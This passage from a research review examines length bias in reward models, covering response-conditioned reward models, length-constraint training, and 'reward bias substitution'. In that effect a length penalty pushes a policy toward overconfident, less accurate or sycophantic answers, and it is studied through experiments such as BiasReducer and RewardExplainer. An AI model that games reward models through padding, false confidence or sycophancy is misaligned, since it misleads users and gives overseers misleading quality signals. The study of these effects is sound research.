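- The rejected answer should score higher with its prompt plus a limit that the answer meets than with the original prompt.

Write x₁ for the prompt with the broken limit and x₂ for the prompt with the limit that is met. The loss for the new comparisons is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x₁, chosen)) − λ · log σ(r(x₂, rejected) − r(x, rejected))

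where λ balances the two kinds. The answer is identical on both sides of each comparison, so a preference for longer answers can't help. The model has to relate the answer's length to the limit. Training also includes the original pairs, which teach quality.

The second comparison has an odd premise, since an answer doesn't get better just because someone asked for its length, but it prevents a shortcut. With only the first kind of comparison, the version with a limit always loses, so the model can lower its score whenever it sees a limit. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, accuracy on quality fell to roughly the standard model's level and accuracy on limits fell below 50%.

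To measure quality separately from length, they had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the rejected answer longer and once with it shorter. Twenty volunteers who judged samples of these pairs on content alone agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent for reward models built on three instruction-tuned language models.

| Training data and base model | Standard | ODIN | Response-conditioned |
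|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Qwen2-1.5B | 60.8 | 63.6 | 71.5 |
| OpenAssistant, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3 | 67.6 | 73.1 |
| OpenAssistant, Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6 | 60.9 | 72.4 |
| Anthropic, Qwen2-1.5B | 58.7 | 59.6 | 61.2 |
| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Anthropic, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 | 64.1 | 69.2 |

The response-conditioned model is the most accurate in every row, but its large gains in the first three rows are uncertain. Its accuracies in those rows correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 312 pairs, while nearly all of the other models' accuracies fit 376 pairs. The models may therefore have been tested on different versions of the test set. On Anthropic's data, all of the accuracies fit 312 pairs, and the response-conditioned model leads ODIN by 0.3 to 5.1 points, with a margin of error of about five points on each accuracy.

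The evidence that reward models can learn to check length limits is much clearer. When two answers were equally good but only one met the stated limit, standard models chose that answer about 50% of the time, while response-conditioned models chose it 85% to 93% of the time.

Cai and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter reward models to train a smaller policy with PPO. With the response-conditioned model, the policy's answers averaged 277 words and beat the starting model's 49% of the time. With the standard reward model, they averaged 597 words and won 40% of the time, and with ODIN, they averaged 336 words and won 45% of the time. The judge's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion, which gave the shorter answers an advantage.

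They also built a version for DPO, which trained models to follow length limits without sacrificing content. When the maximum lengths averaged 180 words, a Llama policy trained this way wrote 119 words on average, met 95% of the limits and beat the starting model 65% of the time. The same model trained with extended LIFT met 99% of the limits by writing about seven words, and almost never beat the starting model.

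The response-conditioned model learns to treat length as something a user can ask for. When the prompt gives no limit, length is not supposed to affect the score. Cai and colleagues rewrote the same answers at three lengths, and the model's scores stayed nearly level. For an ordinary request, then, it behaves like a reward model that ignores length, so someone still has to choose how long the answer should be.

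### Results by task

None of these papers reports separate results for summarising, rewriting, translating and brainstorming. Bu and colleagues tested on web questions, technical questions and conversation, and the forums in their Reddit test differ by subject rather than task.

The closest results concern policies or don't isolate length. *LIFEBench* (2025) tests whether language models follow length instructions in question answering, summarisation, reasoning and creative writing, with targets from 16 to 8,192 words. It finds that they struggle most with long texts, but it doesn't test reward models. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* roughly separates scores by task for prompts without length limits. After LIFT, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell from 5.30 to 4.77 on mathematics, coding and reasoning, and rose from 8.74 to 9.21 on writing, role-playing, extraction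 and knowledge questions. The benchmark has only 80 questions, so neither change is certain.

ArmoRM has a network that weights its ratings by prompt, but on RMB its accuracy varied between tasks nearly as much as that of the 2024 Skywork model, which has no such network. Adapting to the prompt evidently didn't make ArmoRM's accuracy consistent across tasks.

Adapting to the task might add little accuracy. In Oh and colleagues' data, people tended to prefer the longer answer in all three tasks, so a model that adapted to the task would still favor longer answers in each, only by different amounts. The gain would be larger if people clearly preferred shorter answers in some tasks, as they might for certain rewriting requests.

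This would be easy to examine with the adaptive model, because its third head gives a single number for every prompt. Once the length scores are on a common scale, averaging that number separately for summarising, rewriting, translation and brainstorming prompts would show whether the model treats the tasks differently. Comparing the averages with how often people choose the longer answer in each task would show whether the differences are in the right direction.

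## Does correcting for length shift the problem to other features?

Correcting for length can shift the problem to other features. In one training experiment, a penalty on length made a language model's answers shorter, but also more confident and less accurate. It is unclear how often published corrections do this, because few researchers have checked. There is better evidence for a related problem, where a correction removes the correlation with length across prompts but creates a new one within each prompt.

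### The argument for substitution

Long answers differ from short ones in more than length. For example, they may hedge more or contain more formatting. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a reward model usually rewards several such features at once, so a policy that can no longer gain from one of them will exploit the others. They call this reward bias substitution. It occurs only if the reward model still favours another superficial feature that is correlated with length in the answers the policy can write.

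Their mathematical model has three features, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters for true quality, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length from the sum. If the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated, then the correction changes the best policy's averages by

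change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in accuracy = −(correlation of length with accuracy) / β

The correlations are across the starting model's answers, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The uncorrected reward increased length and, with it, any feature positively correlated with length. The correction removes that indirect increase. The table applies the formulas to four starting models with β = 1.

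| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but another feature moved |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and benchmark, so their benchmark scores are the same. No test on a fixed set of answers can tell these outcomes apart, even if it uses the true quality of each answer. This proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

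"Substitution" here means any change in another superficial feature, in either direction, as long as true quality doesn't improve. This includes the third row, where confidence falls and the policy exploits it less than before. The name suggests an increase, and the proof would also work in that case. If the correlation in that row were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5.

A second theorem states that one can distinguish the outcomes by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction, both on true quality and on every superficial feature of interest. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The hard part in practice is measuring true quality.

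Lamparth and colleagues also looked for a link between length and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post. A reward that favours short answers might therefore also favour sycophantic ones.

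### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

The direct test of substitution used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with the reward

reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

Lamparth and colleagues trained four policies at each of three penalty strengths, λ = 0, 4 and 8. The table compares the policies trained with no penalty (λ = 0) to those trained with the strongest (λ = 8).

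| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia test with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Sycophancy did not change significantly, even though it is linked with length. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

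The penalty was very strong, though. On the Bradley–Terry scale, eight points per 100 tokens means that an answer 100 tokens shorter than an otherwise equal one is preferred at odds of about 3,000 to 1. The length penalty that Huang and colleagues tested was only about 0.4 points per 100 tokens. This reward model also had only a weak preference for longer answers before the correction, so most of the eight-point penalty was a new reward for brevity. Its effects may be weak evidence about a correction that removes only the existing bias.

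The cause of the rise in confidence is also uncertain. The paper attributes it to optimisation shifting from length to confidence, which reward models tend to favour. But a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" adds tokens, so a length penalty encourages the policy to drop it even if confidence has no effect on the reward model's score. Users get an overconfident model either way, but removing the reward model's preference for confidence would help only if the paper's explanation is right.

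### How a correction can fail within a prompt

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections using best-of-n selection with five reward models. Huang and colleagues' calibration method subtracts a curve fitted to scores and lengths, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a direction from the reward model's activations.

On AlpacaEval's general instructions, calibration nearly eliminated the pooled correlation with length, reducing it from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, all four leading reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the same four models favoured longer answers more strongly after calibration than before.

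An invented example shows how this can happen. A reward model scores three answers to a simple question and three to a broad one. Within each question, scores have no linear relationship with length, and the answer of middle length scores highest. But the model gives all the answers to the broad question higher scores than those to the simple one.

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Fitted length term | Corrected score |
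|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| | 200 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | 300 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Broad question | 500 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| | 600 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| | 700 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

A straight line fitted to all six answers rises by 0.6 points per 100 words, and the correction subtracts that rise. This lowers the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.92 to zero, but it changes the correlation within each prompt from zero to −0.98. Best-of-three selection now returns the shortest answer instead of the middle one.

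The correction removed a difference between the prompts' scores that never affected the choice of answer. As explained earlier, preference data don't determine this kind of offset. If all three scores for the broad question were 2.8 points lower, the fitted line would be flat and the correction would do nothing.

This could also explain the opposite results on the two benchmarks. If prompts that lead to long answers also tend to get high scores, the fitted curve rises with length, and subtracting it penalises longer answers to the same prompt. In mathematics, hard problems may lead to long solutions that are often wrong, so the curve would fall with length and subtracting it would reward longer answers.

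The practical effects were mixed. In the re-test, the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. Only two of the losses in quality exceeded the margin of error. Removing a direction still helped most of the reward models, consistent with the earlier results.

Lamparth and colleagues propose subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the correction. In the example above, this would make the fitted line flat and leave the scores unchanged.

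### One correction for several tasks

Centring on each prompt doesn't help if the bias differs between tasks. Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points per 100 words in summarisation and subtracts 0.2 in mathematics, beyond what length contributes to quality. With equal numbers of answers and similar spreads of length, the average bias is +0.1. Subtracting that leaves +0.3 in summarisation and −0.3 in mathematics. The overall bias is now zero, but the bias in mathematics is larger than before.

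A real reward model's length bias can vary between tasks in this way. The AllenAI model discussed earlier appeared to reward length on general requests and penalised padding in mathematics. A single length correction would probably make one of these biases worse.

The effect of a length correction also depends on the answers used to fit it. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model's score first fell with length and then rose. With the same reward model and starting policy, a correction fitted on short answers raised true quality by 0.14, while one fitted on answers of average length lowered it by 0.10. A developer who fits a correction on short chat answers should therefore test it again before using it on long summaries.

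Fitting a separate correction for each task would avoid the problem of averaging across tasks, but it would still treat any real preference for longer answers as bias. Brainstorming may well need a different allowance for that preference than translation does.

### Correcting several features at once

BiasReducer, a method that Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, chooses its corrections for each new dataset. It covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each one, it finds a direction c in the reward model's activations that varies with the feature, then changes the weights w of the last layer:

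new w = w − λ · [(w · c) / (c · c)] · c

With λ = 1, moving along c no longer changes the score. The method picks the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points. For a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly they affect the scores there and combines up to four edits, without requiring labels for which answers people preferred in that dataset.

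The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five reward models. RRM is a competing method that trains the reward model further on additional pairs.

| Test | Original | RRM | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

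Arena-StyleConflict is the set of Chatbot Arena pairs described earlier, in which the user always preferred the shorter answer. Always picking the shorter answer would score 100%, so the 18-point gain doesn't show that the reward models became better judges. RM-Bench's hard pairs have a similar limitation, since the correct answer always has the plainer style. A reward model corrected so heavily that it favors shorter, plainer answers could score very well on both tests.

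It's unclear how well BiasReducer preserves ordinary accuracy. The two-point limit applies to pairs from the collection used to build the edits, and Liu and colleagues report no results on a general benchmark such as RewardBench 2.

Choosing a single edit for each dataset worked better than using the same edit throughout on two of the three tests. It gained 15.7 points on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.0 on JudgeBiasBench, compared with 10.1 and 1.0 for a single edit chosen on the original data. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the fixed edit did slightly better (6.6 against 6.2).

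BiasReducer estimates its directions from answers to many prompts pooled together. When Liu and colleagues instead estimated them from differences between two answers to the same prompt, the gains shrank by 3 to 15 points. All three tests compare answers to the same prompt, so the edits based on pooled answers did change choices within prompts in the intended direction. Pooling may cause the problem in the numerical example, but it evidently doesn't ruin every correction.

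The policy results are more direct evidence on whether the problem shifts to other features. Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two policies against RM-Mistral-7B, one with the edits and one without, and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Policy and reward | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
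| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edited reward led to shorter answers without lowering quality or increasing sycophancy. With 100 prompts, the differences in sycophancy amount to four and eight answers, so the safest reading is that sycophancy didn't get noticeably worse. Claude also rated whether answers were more confident than their evidence justified, but the paper doesn't report those results. They would have been the most informative, because confidence is the feature that rose in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

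Testing a fixed list of seven features can't reveal a shift to a feature outside the list. In *RewardExplainer*, also published in September, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to find biases without such a list. They train a language model to describe in words why a reward model scored one answer above another. To check a description, they add the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. They then use descriptions that pass both checks as preferred examples for DPO training.

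Across three reward models, this training raised the share of descriptions that pass both checks from 25–40% to 38–48%. GPT-4o's descriptions passed both checks 35–38% of the time. More than half of the trained model's descriptions still failed at least one check, so a developer would need to test any suspected bias before correcting it.

To correct a bias, He and colleagues insert the suspect behaviour into rejected answers, leave the chosen answers unchanged and train the reward model on the resulting pairs. They report that this reduces reward hacking and largely preserves the reward model's general ability to judge answers. But because the inserted behaviour always appears in the rejected answer, the training might teach a reward model to dislike a harmless feature. Zhang and colleagues found that about a hundred one-sided pairs could create a preference for lists.

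### How general is substitution?

The theory applies to any correction that researchers have tested only on fixed answers, but it shows that the problem can shift to other features, not that it is likely to. The direct evidence comes from one policy, one reward model and one unusually strong penalty. The re-test of calibration doesn't add a second example, because it measured length and answer quality but not confidence, sycophancy or other features, and its failures could be due to overcorrection alone.

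Published studies can't rule out substitution either. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to show that one bias had been removed without another replacing it. Twelve reported better policies but didn't track a stated set of other features, and none measured the policy's confidence. BiasReducer's policy results suggest that answers can get shorter without becoming more sycophantic, but they don't settle what happens to confidence. Substitution has been shown to be a risk with strong length penalties, but it hasn't been tested for most other corrections.
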